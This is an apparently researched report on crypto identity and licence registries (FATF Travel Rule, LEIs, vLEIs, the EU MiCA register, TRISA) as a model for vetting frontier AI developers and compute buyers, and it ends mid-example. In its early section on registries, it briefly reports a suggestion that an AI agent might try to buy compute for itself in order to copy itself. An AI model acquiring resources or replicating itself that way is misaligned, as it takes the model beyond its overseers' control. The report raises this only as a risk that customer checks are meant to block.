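# Identity and licence registries for crypto firms as a model for frontier AI developers and large compute buyers

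## What can a registry tell one firm about another?

A registry is a list of organisations that one party keeps and others consult. Governments keep registries of companies, banks and money transmitters, and some industries keep their own. Crypto businesses use several kinds at once, because international rules require them to identify the business on the other side of a transfer before they share their customers' data. Similar registries could, in principle, let cloud companies, AI companies and regulators confirm an AI developer's identity and legal status. But most places do not license AI developers, so there may be no licence to confirm.

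Crypto exchanges and cloud companies need to know much the same things about an unfamiliar firm. A customer of one crypto exchange might want to send $20,000 worth of bitcoin to an account at another exchange, which the first exchange's staff have never heard of. A cloud company might get an order to rent several thousand AI chips in its data centres from a firm with a decent website and no history as a customer.

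A firm needs to know whether the other company exists as a legal entity, which can sign a contract and be sued, and whether the person writing on its behalf has the authority to act for it. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that points to a checked public record of one legal entity, helps with the first check. The second is needed because an impostor can use a real company's name. In a footnote to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that a customer might even be an AI agent trying to acquire computing power for itself, for instance to copy itself. They wanted sellers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity stood behind every order.

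A firm also needs to know another firm's legal status, meaning whether an authority has recorded it as licensed, registered, filed, exempt, suspended, or not covered by the rules. Status depends on the authority as well as the firm, so the same exchange can hold a licence in one country and break the law by serving customers in another.

A firm would also like to know about the other firm's conduct. A crypto exchange cares whether another exchange screens its own customers and protects the data it receives, while a cloud company cares what a buyer will do with the chips. Registries can show a firm's identity and legal status, but they offer at most hints about its conduct.

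The case of Cryptomus, a crypto payments platform, shows that a corporate registry can confirm that a firm exists without showing whether it complies with the law. In October 2025 Canada's anti-money-laundering regulator, FINTRAC, fined the company behind the platform, Xeltox Enterprises, C$176.9 million, the largest penalty the agency had ever imposed, as Maiya Keidan reported for Reuters. FINTRAC found that Xeltox had failed to report transactions despite reasonable grounds to suspect a link to money from trafficking in child sexual abuse material. Anyone who searched for Xeltox's corporate record could have confirmed that it was a real company, incorporated in British Columbia. Ten months before the fine, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had noted that dozens of currency dealers, money transmitters and crypto exchanges shared its Vancouver street address, and that none of them was physically there.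 The shared address should have made a careful counterparty curious, but it would not have revealed that Xeltox was failing to report transactions.

When a registry does give some sign of a firm's conduct, the sign usually comes late. FINTRAC's *Money Services Business Registry* lists a business as registered, expired, ceased or revoked. FINTRAC applies "revoked" to businesses that did not answer a request for clarification, gave the agency no assistance, or turned out to be ineligible. The label is a reason to ask further, but it does not show whether the business neglected a letter or did something worse.

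### Why crypto exchanges have to ask

The exchange in the example is required to ask. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. Countries write its recommendations into their own laws, and FATF assesses how well they have done so but does not license anyone itself. In October 2018 it extended the standard to crypto-assets and the businesses that deal in them, which it named virtual asset service providers (VASPs).

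Under FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021), a VASP is a person or company that, as a business and on behalf of others, does at least one of these things:

- exchanges crypto-assets for ordinary money
- exchanges one crypto-asset for another
- transfers crypto-assets
- holds them, or the means of controlling them, for customers
- provides financial services connected with an issuer's sale of a crypto-asset

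EU law calls such a business a crypto-asset service provider (CASP). The definition depends on the services a firm provides, regardless of what it calls itself. It excludes firms that only supply internet or cloud services to a crypto business.

The Travel Rule is FATF's requirement that details of the sender and the recipient accompany a crypto transfer between VASPs. FATF adapted it from an older rule for bank wires. The sending exchange passes on the sender's name, account number and one more identifying detail, such as a home address, a national identity number, or a date and place of birth. In crypto, the account number can be a wallet address (the string of characters that marks where the assets sit). The exchange also sends the recipient's name and wallet address. Each exchange verifies its own customer's details. Countries may require less information for transfers below 1,000 dollars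 or euros. The sending exchange must send the data before the transfer or along with it.

This works only if the exchange knows where to send the data, and here crypto differs from banking. A transfer can settle between two wallet addresses on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who holds what, with no intermediary. Two exchanges that have never dealt with each other can therefore move assets between their customers. The personal details can go by a separate channel, but the sending exchange must first know which firm, if any, controls the receiving address. In 2021 FATF knew of no proven technical method for determining this from the address alone in every case.

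FATF divides the work into three phases. The exchange first finds out whether it is sending to a VASP, since the recipient may hold the assets in a private wallet. It then identifies the VASP, for example from a reliable database. Finally, it decides whether that firm is a fit counterparty to receive customer data, so that it doesn't unknowingly deal with criminals or sanctioned parties. In this last phase, FATF also expects the exchange to judge whether the other firm can keep the data confidential, because a customer's name and home address, linked to the location of their crypto, would be useful to a thief. The exchange need not repeat the whole process for every transfer to a firm it has already checked, but it should refresh its information periodically, and sooner if it learns of a penalty or another warning sign.

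FATF cautions that the 2021 guidance does not reflect later changes to its standards. The Travel Rule has kept spreading. In a survey that FATF (2026) published in July, 83% of responding jurisdictions had passed legislation to implement it, compared with the 73% FATF gives for 2025. But almost half of the jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it.

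### Frontier developers and the buyers of compute

No international body plays FATF's role for cloud companies. When Egan and Heim made their proposal in 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

Those customers want compute, the computing power and infrastructure needed to train and run AI models. A compute buyer is an organisation that buys AI chips or rents large amounts of computing power, and any check on it has to account for which of the two it does. As Egan and Heim point out, a country cannot recall exported chips or control their use, while a cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut off access at any time. A chip seller therefore has to judge a buyer correctly before delivery, while a cloud company can keep checking a customer after access begins.

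Frontier models, loosely the most capable AI models of their day, use the most training compute. Researchers have defined them as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities". That definition is sensible but would be awkward as a condition for registration, because somebody would have to test a model before anyone knew whether its developer belonged on the register. Legislators have preferred to set a threshold for training compute. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

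A chip that performed a million billion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. So anyone who trains a frontier model either owns a great many chips or is a very large customer of a cloud company.

The same law defines a frontier developer as a person or organisation that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

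Counting operations is practical because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that chip-hours convert into operations. But a developer defined this way can be harder to identify than a VASP, which tends to be visible because it has to find customers. A company that began a sufficiently large training run last week is already a frontier developer, and perhaps only the company and its compute supplier know. If it has spread the work over several suppliers, possibly none of them can see the total.

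An access regime is the set of rules for who may obtain large-scale compute or the most capable AI models, and what proof they must provide. Some access regimes are law, such as the export controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022. Others are the policies of a single company. A registry supplies evidence about a firm, but the access regime determines what, if anything, that evidence qualifies the firm to obtain. One cloud company might require a licence, another might accept a filing, and a third might ignore official lists.

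### From licence to filing

The strength of a registry entry as evidence depends on what checks, if any, someone made before recording it. The kinds of record can be roughly ranked on this basis, with private customer checks considered separately.

| Kind of record | What happens first | What a stranger can infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | An authority examines the firm and may refuse it | The firm met a standard, and the authority has not withdrawn its permission |
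| Registration | An authority makes limited checks and adds the firm to a list | The firm met the conditions for a place on the list |
| Notification or filing | The firm hands over information | The firm made these statements on this date |
| Private customer check (KYC) | A seller examines its own customer | Usually nothing, because the seller keeps the result |

FATF's guidance describes a thorough examination in which a VASP shows before launch that its controls against money laundering work, or will work once it opens. The authority may assess whether the compliance staff are competent and trustworthy, and it should prevent criminals and their associates from owning or running the firm. Afterwards, the firm needs approval for substantial changes in its shareholders or business. A registry entry based on these checks offers some evidence about the firm's conduct, if only because the authority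 has rejected the worst applicants it could recognise.

Official terms do not match the scale above. FATF's standard lets countries either license or register VASPs, and its guidance recommends the same criteria for both, so a country may examine firms closely and call the result a registration. Elsewhere, registration means much less. FINTRAC says it shows only that a business has met the legal requirements to register, and that the agency neither endorses nor licenses the business. The US register was lower still on the scale and amounted to a filing. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, listed 39,713 money services businesses on its *MSB Registration Web site* (2012), but explained that it published their submissions exactly as received and did not verify them.

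Requiring firms to register does not improve the quality of a registry. It makes a missing name more suspicious but adds little to what a reader can conclude from a listed one. Money services businesses, for example, must register with FINTRAC before they operate in Canada. From 1 January 2027, under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a filing on its identity and ownership. The state will publish the names of developers that have filed.

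The private check, which banks developed and call know-your-customer (KYC), has no fixed place on the scale because no authority vouches for the result. It may be more thorough than a licence check, or it may be a formality. It is also the only kind of record in the table that a seller can aim directly at conduct, by asking a customer what the chips are for or by reading news about its owners. But the result does not carry over from one seller to the next. FATF lets each VASP decide whom to deal with based on its own risk assessment, so two exchanges can reach opposite conclusions about the same counterparty. Egan and Heim would have the government set the requirements for compute providers and receive reports on high-risk customers, but the providers would still do the checking.

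An empty search result is harder to interpret than any of these. FATF requires, at a minimum, that a VASP be licensed or registered in the country where it was created. Other countries may require their own licence or registration, so a lawful exchange can be missing from the list in the country where its customers live. A bank that deals in crypto may appear only on the list of banks, and FATF suggests that countries make this clear so that other firms do not drop the bank needlessly. The firm may also be operating illegally, and FATF reports that countries still have difficulty identifying who is carrying on VASP business. For the cloud company with the large order, an empty result is normal. In a country that does not license AI developers, a search for a licence finds nothing, whether or not the company is honest.

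## How does an identifier prove which company is which?

A seller can identify a company even when there is no licence to look up. Names are unreliable for this because two unrelated firms can share one, and the same firm's name can be translated on one official list and abbreviated on another. A number from a national company register is more precise, but it helps only people who know which register it came from and can read that register. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) avoids both problems because the same code works in every country and anyone can look up its record for free.

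### Who runs the LEI system

Regulators wanted a code like this after the 2008 financial crisis, when they could not identify the parties to transactions across different markets. The G20 governments asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, to organise the work. In June 2014 the board founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit in Basel. According to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, a Regulatory Oversight Committee oversees the whole system, and the Swiss supervisor of foundations supervises GLEIF itself. The committee's members represent public authorities from around the world.

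GLEIF leaves other organisations to issue LEIs. Under its *Service Level Agreement (SLA)* (2024), it accredits these issuers, verifies their accreditation every year and publishes all their records in one database. There were 40 issuers in August 2026. A company chooses one and pays for its LEI, and the issuer pays GLEIF a fixed fee for each LEI it manages. Those fees came to $18.6 million in 2025, nearly all of GLEIF's income, so GLEIF has a financial interest in more firms having LEIs.

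Almost any organisation that can sign a contract can have a Legal Entity Identifier. ISO 17442, the international standard that defines the code, covers companies, partnerships, trusts, investment funds and government bodies (ISO, 2020). It excludes private individuals unless they act as a business, as sole traders do.

### From application to record

An applicant sends its details to the issuer, which checks them against the applicant's entry in an official source, such as a business register, from a list that GLEIF keeps. In *The LEI in Numbers*, GLEIF's chief executive calls this check corroboration and reports that issuers had fully corroborated 87.9% of LEIs by the end of June 2026, meaning that every item in the record matched a public official source (Kech, 2026).

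The finished record holds:

- the entity's legal name, legal form and addresses
- the register where the issuer found it, and its registration number there
- its direct parent and its ultimate parent, or a reason for not giving them
- whether the entity is still operating
- the status of the record itself, with the dates of its last update and next renewal

An LEI comes up for renewal every year, when the company and the issuer recheck its details. If the company does not renew, the record's status changes to "lapsed". A lapsed record may still be accurate. Readers cannot tell from the status whether the company decided not to pay or has moved, changed hands or stopped answering its post. If the entity has closed down, the status should be "retired" instead.

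Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, objected to people treating lapsed LEIs as invalid. According to WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs*, he argued that a code and its attached data both remain valid without renewal. This is fair for the code, because an issuer never reassigns it to another company, but harder to accept for the data, because the purpose of renewal is to catch outdated details.

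### How many records are current?

GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for August covers 3,416,672 records from 235 countries and territories. Of these, 3,157,150 belong to entities that are still operating. GLEIF calls these LEIs "active", which can mislead because the count includes lapsed LEIs and excludes only retired ones. The 1,195,418 lapsed LEIs make up 35% of all records and about 38% of those for operating entities. That leaves just under two million operating entities with an up-to-date record.

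Coverage varies widely by country, mostly because firms get LEIs when a rule requires them to. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) for the first quarter counted about 345,000 LEIs in India and only about 4,000 in Brazil. In March the Reserve Bank of India made LEIs compulsory for everyone in the financial markets it regulates, and over the next three months the number in India grew by 7.1%, the fastest rate anywhere. Tesseract Academy's *Open research, August 2026* (2026) counted 358,275 in the United States in mid-August.

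Having many LEIs does not mean keeping them up. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEIs, worked out lapse rates from GLEIF's statistics for April 2026:

| Country | Lapsed share of operating entities' LEIs |
|---|---|
| United States | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 55% |
| France | 44% |
| Germany | 22% |
| India | 15% |

LEI Worldwide credits India's low lapse rate to the central bank, which ties the LEI to banking obligations that continue after the first application. It also notes that the countries with the highest lapse rates have the most sellers, and suspects that sellers compete to issue LEIs but put less effort into renewing them. Either way, a rule that requires an LEI only once, at the start of a relationship, will probably lead to many codes that lapse a year later.

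Only 141,155 LEIs, about 4% of the total, had a recorded relationship with a parent in August 2026, so the higher figures on ownership need careful reading. According to Kech, 99% of LEI holders have reported something about their parents. In August, 94% of records met GLEIF's stricter measure, "complete parent information". GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2025) for October described such records as having "a full and verified set of parent details".

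The gap exists because, according to RapidLEI's *LEI Statistics*, a record also counts as complete if the entity gives a valid reason for not naming a parent. More than nine in ten of the complete records must therefore contain a reason and no parent. Many of the reasons will be good, since plenty of companies and funds have no parent company. But the LEI system traces ownership through legal entities, so if one person owns a company outright, the record will not name that person. A seller who wants to know who is behind a newly formed buyer will have to ask.

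GLEIF also scores the quality of its data using automated checks, for instance on whether a record is complete and consistent. In August the average score was 99.99 out of 100. Timeliness scored 100 even though more than a third of all records had lapsed, so overdue renewals evidently do not lower the score. The checks also miss some errors. Anyone can challenge a record, and 2,750 of the 3,990 challenges that closed in August led to a change.

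### The case for LEIs in crypto

In April 2021 GLEIF tried to persuade FATF to build LEIs into its guidance for crypto businesses. According to GLEIF's *Response to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Public Consultation* (2021), only about 30 national authorities published data on VASPs, and only some of those included LEIs. Each list had its own way of translating and abbreviating names, so it took a lot of manual work to tell whether a VASP on one country's list was the same firm as a VASP on another's.

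GLEIF asked FATF to make the LEI a required identifier for licensing and registration. An exchange could then search for a firm's code from one list in all the others, and regulators could use it when writing to each other about the firm. The exchange would also get the firm's corporate structure and the history of changes to its record, which a list of names and addresses does not provide.

This is a strong argument about matching records. But GLEIF also suggested that with universal LEIs, the anonymity of VASPs and the risks they could pose "could be eliminated". An identifier makes a dishonest exchange easier to recognise again if somebody recorded its earlier conduct, but it cannot do what GLEIF suggested.

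Adoption of the LEI has been gradual. GLEIF's *Response to the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2021) mentions that the LEI became an optional field in IVMS101, the common format for messages between VASPs. FATF's rule on payment transparency, updated in 2025, refers to the LEI as an identifier for legal entities, and the EU requires crypto firms to have one before they can get a licence.

GLEIF uses validation agents to help get LEIs to firms that lack them. A validation agent is a business that already checks its customers' identities and uses those checks to obtain and maintain LEIs for them. In May 2023 VerifyVASP, a Singapore company that carries Travel Rule messages between VASPs, became the first validation agent to work only in crypto, according to GLEIF (2023). When an exchange joins, VerifyVASP can use its usual checks on new clients to support the exchange's application to an accredited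 LEI issuer. Once the issuer provides the LEI, VerifyVASP can include it in the exchange's messages.

The exchange avoids a second round of paperwork, and the firms it trades with receive an identifier along with the customer data. But a careless agent could pass its mistakes on, although the issuer remains responsible for the accuracy of the record. GLEIF is still recruiting agents. It added one in 2025 and appointed eMudhra in September 2026. eMudhra will use its own customer identification and onboarding in this role, according to Macdonald (2026) in *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*.

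### Testing a real code

GLEIF's announcement about VerifyVASP ends with GLEIF's own LEI: 506700GE1G29325QX363.

The first four characters mark a block of codes that only one issuer can assign, so two issuers cannot give out the same code. The next fourteen distinguish the entity from others registered with that issuer. ISO deliberately gave the characters no other meaning. They do not indicate a country or an industry, so a company can keep its code if it moves or changes its business.

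The last two characters, 63, are check digits. The site docs.rs, which hosts software documentation, reproduces ISO's rule for calculating them, a method known as MOD 97-10. Testing a code takes three steps:

1. Replace each letter with a number, starting from A = 10 and ending with Z = 35. Here G becomes 16, E becomes 14, Q becomes 26 and X becomes 33.
2. Read the result as one long number: 5067001614116293252633363.
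3. Divide it by 97. If the remainder is 1, the code is properly formed.

The remainder is 1, so GLEIF's code passes. If a clerk swaps two neighbouring digits and types 92325 instead of 29325, the remainder becomes 81 and the code fails. The method relies on 97 being a prime number. One wrong digit changes the long number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten, which 97 never divides exactly, so the remainder always changes. Swapping two different neighbouring digits always changes the remainder for the same reason.

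The test is designed only to catch typing errors, and it does that well. About one random code in 97 would pass by chance, and anyone can calculate the right check digits for an invented code. (The calculation replaces the check digits with 00, divides by 97 and subtracts the remainder from 98. For GLEIF's code the remainder is 35, which gives 63.) A lookup in GLEIF's database would expose an invented code, but not a real one that a fraudster had copied from a press release. LEIs are public, so quoting one proves nothing about the sender.

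### Signatures against impostors

GLEIF counters impersonation with the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digitally signed credential that contains the LEI. The holder signs messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the message since.

The signatures form a chain that starts with GLEIF. GLEIF signs a credential for each organisation it has approved to issue vLEIs, which is known as a qualified vLEI issuer. The issuer signs a credential for the company. The company can then instruct the issuer to sign another for a named person in a particular role, such as its finance director. It does this through what GLEIF's *vLEI Ecosystem Governance Framework Glossary* (2026) calls an authorization credential. Each credential refers back to the one before it.

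A chain like this is worthless if an impostor can join it at the start, so the issuer has to check the people who will act for the company. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure. The company should appoint at least three representatives if it has enough staff, and where there are two or more, at least two must sign for the company's credential. The representatives prove who they are with identity documents or an approved national digital identity, such as India's Aadhaar or Singapore's SingPass. They also join the issuer's staff on a live video call, without filters or avatars. During the call, the issuer sends a challenge message that it has never used before, and each representative signs it with a private key, which shows that the person on the screen controls the key. Two members of the issuer's staff must then approve and sign the company's credential.

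Suppose an exchange gets a message from someone who claims to be the finance director of another exchange. If the message has a vLEI signature, the first exchange's software checks that it was made with the finance director's key. An impostor who had only copied the LEI would fail this check. The software then follows the chain back through the company's credential and the issuer's to GLEIF, checking each signature and confirming that none of the credentials has been revoked. Under GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), a credential must fail if an earlier one in its chain has been revoked.

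A company can revoke its credential by sending the issuer a request signed by enough of its representatives. The issuer must act within a set time and report the change, and GLEIF updates the company's page in the LEI database. A separate procedure covers revoking a credential against the company's wishes. If GLEIF removes an issuer, for example because it failed its annual review or let its own LEI lapse, the issuer's customers have 90 days to move to another issuer before their credentials stop working.

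The vLEI also gives companies a reason to renew their LEIs. Provenant, the first qualified issuer, checks the status of a company's LEI just before it issues a vLEI, and its software detects later changes within minutes.

The weak point is the private key. Someone who steals a finance director's key can sign as the finance director until the company notices and revokes the credential. A dishonest finance director can also misuse their own key. Requiring two signatures for the company's own credential makes such abuse harder, and GLEIF's rules make the company liable if its representatives misuse their credentials.

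So far, few organisations can issue vLEIs. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists nine qualified issuers, the newest being TrustAsia, which qualified in October 2026. In November 2025 there were eight, six of them in Asia and one in the United States, and GLEIF's *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025) reported another 17 organisations in the pipeline. At most one of those 17 has qualified since. GLEIF's monthly and quarterly figures cover LEIs but not vLEIs, so the number of vLEIs in use is unclear. Some companies already use vLEIs to prove to the people they phone that a call is genuine. Other uses are at an earlier stage, such as the prototype for sharing financial data across borders that GLEIF tested with the Bank for International Settlements, described in Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*.

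Neither an LEI nor a vLEI is a licence or a judgement of a company's conduct. GLEIF warns in its own rules that a valid vLEI does not mean that a company is honest, obeys the law or is "safe to do business with". Xeltox, as a properly incorporated company, would have been eligible for both. However, another credential with further information about a company can be chained to its vLEI. A regulator could in principle sign a licence in this form, and a computer could check it together with the vLEI. Without such a credential, an exchange that has confirmed another firm's identity still has to look for that firm's licence in an official register.

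## How does a crypto firm confirm that another is licensed?

Once an exchange knows another firm's legal name and LEI, it can look for the firm's licence in an official register. But it often starts with much less, perhaps only a wallet address supplied by a customer. Even if it finds a licence, it still has to decide whether to trust the firm with its customers' personal data.

### What FATF expects of an exchange

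FATF leaves each exchange to decide how to carry out the three phases of its counterparty check. The exchange has to start by asking its customer whether there is a VASP on the other side, because the wallet address alone may not reveal this. If the recipient uses a private wallet, there is no firm to check, so the exchange gets the recipient's details from its own customer and keeps them on file. It may also limit or refuse transfers to private wallets.

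If a firm is involved, the exchange has to match its name to a record. FATF wants countries to maintain reliable sources for this, such as lists of licensed firms and registries of the people who ultimately own or control companies. An official list should include at least each VASP's name and registered address, preferably in a machine-readable format. A list that met only this low minimum could confirm that a firm had a licence without showing what the licence was for.

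The last phase, deciding whether the firm is fit to receive customer data, takes the most judgement. The exchange can ask the firm about its owners and its controls against money laundering. For these questions, FATF mentions the Wolfsberg questionnaire, a form that banks use to vet each other. The exchange should verify the answers independently, and FATF suggests looking at court decisions, enforcement actions, reputable newspapers and assessments of the firm's home country, among other sources. The exchange should also confirm that the firm's controls are independently audited, although FATF accepts an internal audit.

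A licensed firm can fail this phase. If the exchange reasonably believes the firm would not keep customer data safe, FATF lets the exchange withhold the data and still make the transfer. To do so, the exchange must consider the money-laundering risk acceptable and have an alternative procedure that its supervisor can review. A firm from a country without a Travel Rule can still pass, because the exchange can require it by contract to follow the rule.

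FATF sets no interval for the periodic refresh, so one exchange might do it every quarter and another every three years, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

### The EU's register of licensed firms

The EU publishes much more than FATF's minimum. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since December 2024, a crypto firm generally needs authorisation from a national authority. It can then serve customers in other member states without a second licence, an arrangement called passporting. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, publishes a central register of authorised crypto firms.

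As of June 2026, ESMA's *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)* offered an interim register of five tables in CSV format, which any spreadsheet program can open. One lists authorised CASPs, the EU's legal term for VASPs, and another lists firms that provide crypto services in breach of the law. The other three cover the issuers of two kinds of crypto-asset designed to hold a steady value, and the white papers that describe other crypto-assets. ESMA planned to move the register into its own IT systems around mid-2026.

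National authorities and the European Banking Authority supply the information in the file, and ESMA publishes a new version every week. A newly licensed firm may therefore be missing for several days, and a firm that has just lost its licence may still be listed as licensed. When an authority withdraws a licence, the firm stays in the file with the withdrawal date. This is more useful than deleting the firm, because readers can tell that it once had a licence.

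The register includes white papers that, ESMA warns, no authority has reviewed or approved. A token's promoter could therefore truthfully advertise that its white paper is in an official EU register, even if no official had read it.

For CASPs, the entries are more substantial. Article 109 of MiCA, which ESMA reproduces in its online rulebook, requires the register to include:

- the firm's name, legal form and LEI, and those of any branches
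- its trading name, address, telephone number, email address and website
- the authority that granted the licence, with contact details
- the crypto services that the firm provides, and when it started or plans to start
- the other member states where it intends to provide them
- any services that it provides under other laws
- the date of authorisation and of any withdrawal

National authorities must also tell ESMA about certain measures they take against a firm, and ESMA adds these to the register. The measures and any licence withdrawal must stay there for five years.

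The register includes LEIs because firms must supply them when they apply. Springlex (2025), a website that reproduces EU legislation, shows that applicants must also give their legal name, every trading name they use and evidence that they appear in the national register of companies. An exchange can therefore trace a brand to the legal entity behind it and look up that entity's corporate record without guessing at spellings.

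### What a licence allows

MiCA distinguishes ten crypto services and gives each a letter. *Forensic MiCA CASP Licensing-Success Analysis*, an analysis of 177 records from the register in spring 2026, worked out how often each one appeared:

| Code | Service | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| a | Holding crypto-assets for customers (custody) | 66% |
| b | Running a trading platform | 8% |
| c | Exchanging crypto-assets for ordinary money | 51% |
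| d | Exchanging one crypto-asset for another | 44% |
| e | Executing customers' orders | 52% |
| f | Placing crypto-assets with buyers | 10% |
| g | Receiving customers' orders and passing them on | 30% |
| h | Giving advice | 12% |
| i | Managing portfolios | 17% |
| j | Transferring crypto-assets for customers | 60% |

More than a third of the records covered only one or two services. A firm with permission only to give advice appears in the register, but that permission does not cover holding a customer's bitcoin. An exchange therefore needs to check which services a firm is permitted to offer, as well as its name.

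The same file includes firms that entered the market by different routes. A new crypto firm applies for authorisation, while a bank or investment firm that already has a financial licence can notify its authority that it will offer equivalent crypto services. The analysis estimated that 34 of the 51 German records were such notifications. A notifying firm must describe its controls and cannot start until the notification is complete, but anyone who relies on its entry still relies partly on the examination behind its older licence.

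Passporting declarations show where firms intend to offer services, so a firm that lists France may have no French customers. Finance Magnates' *Germany Leads MiCA Register With 22% of CASP Entities* counted 4,592 declared links between firms and other member states, or about 14 per legal entity. German entities accounted for only 7% of these links, which suggests that many of them are mainly interested in customers at home.

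Finance Magnates also found that rows do not match firms one to one. A legal entity can appear in several rows after a change of name or permission, and a brand can operate through several authorised entities. A search for a brand may therefore lead to the wrong company. ESMA has urged investors to check that the specific entity they deal with is authorised.

### Firms outside the register

The file of non-compliant firms contains much less detail. Under Article 110, also in ESMA's rulebook, an entry needs only a trading name or website and the name of the authority that reported it. An LEI is optional, which is sensible because regulators may not know which company runs a website. According to the *Forensic MiCA CASP Licensing-Success Analysis*, the Dutch regulator warned that the exchange MEXC was serving Dutch customers without a licence, and that its location and legal entity were unclear.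 Requiring an LEI would keep firms like this off the list. The law describes the list as non-exhaustive, so a firm's absence from it does not show that the firm is compliant.

A firm's absence from the main file used to be hard to interpret because, until 1 July 2026, countries could let existing crypto firms continue under national law while the firms sought a MiCA licence. Since that date, a firm that serves EU customers has needed a good reason to be missing from the register. It might have received its licence in the past few days, or it might be a foreign firm that relies on a narrow exception for customers who approached it on their own initiative.

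### Registration without a licence

Ireland has had both an anti-money-laundering register and a licensing system. Before MiCA, the Central Bank of Ireland registered VASPs only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. An entry was evidence that the firm had satisfied the central bank on those subjects, but not that it had enough capital, could keep customers' assets safe or had reliable computer systems. Registration also gave the firm no right to serve the rest of the EU.

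A MiCA authorisation covers all of this, so the central bank made registered VASPs go through the full application process. An Irish firm could therefore have been on an official register for years without meeting the standard for a licence. The same caution applies to FINTRAC's registry in Canada. An exchange can use such a register to confirm that an authority knows about a firm, but it has to investigate the rest itself.

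### How Travel Rule directories work

An exchange needs more than a licence register, even a detailed one, to send customer data safely. The ESMA file lists a firm's email address and website, but not the address of the server that receives Travel Rule messages or the key for encrypting them. Exchanges get these from a Travel Rule directory, a list that an industry network runs so that its members can find, authenticate and message each other.

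One such network is the Travel Rule Information Sharing Architecture (TRISA), which publishes its software openly. TRISA's *Global Directory Service* stores each member's server address and public keys and issues the certificates that members use to prove who they are. Customer data goes directly between members, so TRISA never collects it.

A firm that wants to join TRISA fills in an online form, described in TRISA's *Registration*. It gives its main regulator, the rules that apply to it and the transfer size above which it must comply with the Travel Rule. It also gives its legal name, address and national identifier, as the sample in TRISA's *TRIXO Form* shows. TRISA emails the firm's technical contacts, who complete the remaining steps, and then TRISA's administrators review the application. TRISA says it issues certificates only after "extended validation". But some answers, such as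 whether the firm protects personal data, are just yes or no, and an administrator would have trouble verifying them from a distance.

If the administrators approve the firm, TRISA gives it an identity certificate, a digital document that ties a public key to a named organisation and to the internet domain of its server. The application has fields for the organisation's name, city, country and domain, such as trisa.example.com. A certificate authority, which other members' software already trusts, signs these details together with the public key. Anyone who connects to the server can then check that the name, domain and key belong together. If the firm changes its name or domain, it needs a new certificate.

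The firm must also keep the matching private key secret. TRISA can create the key and email it in an encrypted file, or the firm can create its own and send TRISA only a request for a signature. TRISA notes that firms often prefer to create their own, because the private key is then never sent over the network and can stay on secure hardware.

Members can search the directory by name or website. According to TRISA's *Using the GDS API*, a lookup returns the firm's name, country, server address and certificates, and the date TRISA verified it. Firms that TRISA has not verified do not appear. The reply has no fields for an LEI, a licence number or permitted services, so an exchange that finds a firm here still has to check the official register.

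The exchange can then connect to the other firm's server. TRISA's *Certificate Authority* sets out what happens next:

1. The sending exchange connects to the address in the directory and presents its certificate.
2. The receiving exchange confirms that TRISA's certificate authority signed the certificate, and compares the details with the directory.
3. The receiving exchange presents its own certificate, and the sending exchange makes the same checks.
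4. If everything matches, they exchange the customer data over the encrypted connection.

This method is called mutual TLS. Both sides have to prove their identity, whereas on an ordinary secure website usually only the website does. According to TRISA's *FAQ*, members also put the data in a "secure envelope" with its own encryption and digital signature, so the data stays encrypted after it arrives. The receiving exchange can then send back an envelope with its own customer's details.

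TRISA can revoke a certificate if, for instance, someone steals the private key or the firm closes. The standard list of reasons includes "privilege withdrawn" but not the loss of a licence. If a regulator withdrew a member's licence, the certificate would presumably keep working until somebody at TRISA noticed and revoked it.

Commercial networks do their own vetting. Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, asks a VASP to complete a questionnaire and provide documents such as a certificate of incorporation and an extract from the trade register. Sumsub's *VASP Due Diligence* explains that the company compares these with information from its data partners, assesses the firm and, if it passes, monitors it. Under Sumsub's *Onboarding requirements*, each document must be signed, dated and no more than six months old when Sumsub verifies it. Sumsub has discretion to decide whether the result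 is satisfactory, so a rejection reflects its own view of the risk and does not establish the firm's legal status.

An exchange may also fail to find a lawful firm because the firm uses a different network. There are now fewer networks. AAP's April 2026 press release, *VerifyVASP acquires Sygna, consolidating the global Travel Rule network*, describes the purchase as a step towards unifying a fragmented market.

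### A lookup from start to finish

Suppose a customer of a small Dutch exchange wants to send €20,000 in bitcoin to a friend in France who has an account at Coinbase. The Dutch exchange belongs to TRUST, a Travel Rule network. Coinbase launched TRUST in February 2022, according to *TRUST* (2025) by 21 Analytics, which sells software that connects exchanges to the network. In May 2026, the company named Coinbase, PayPal, BitGo and Gemini among the members (21 Analytics, 2026).

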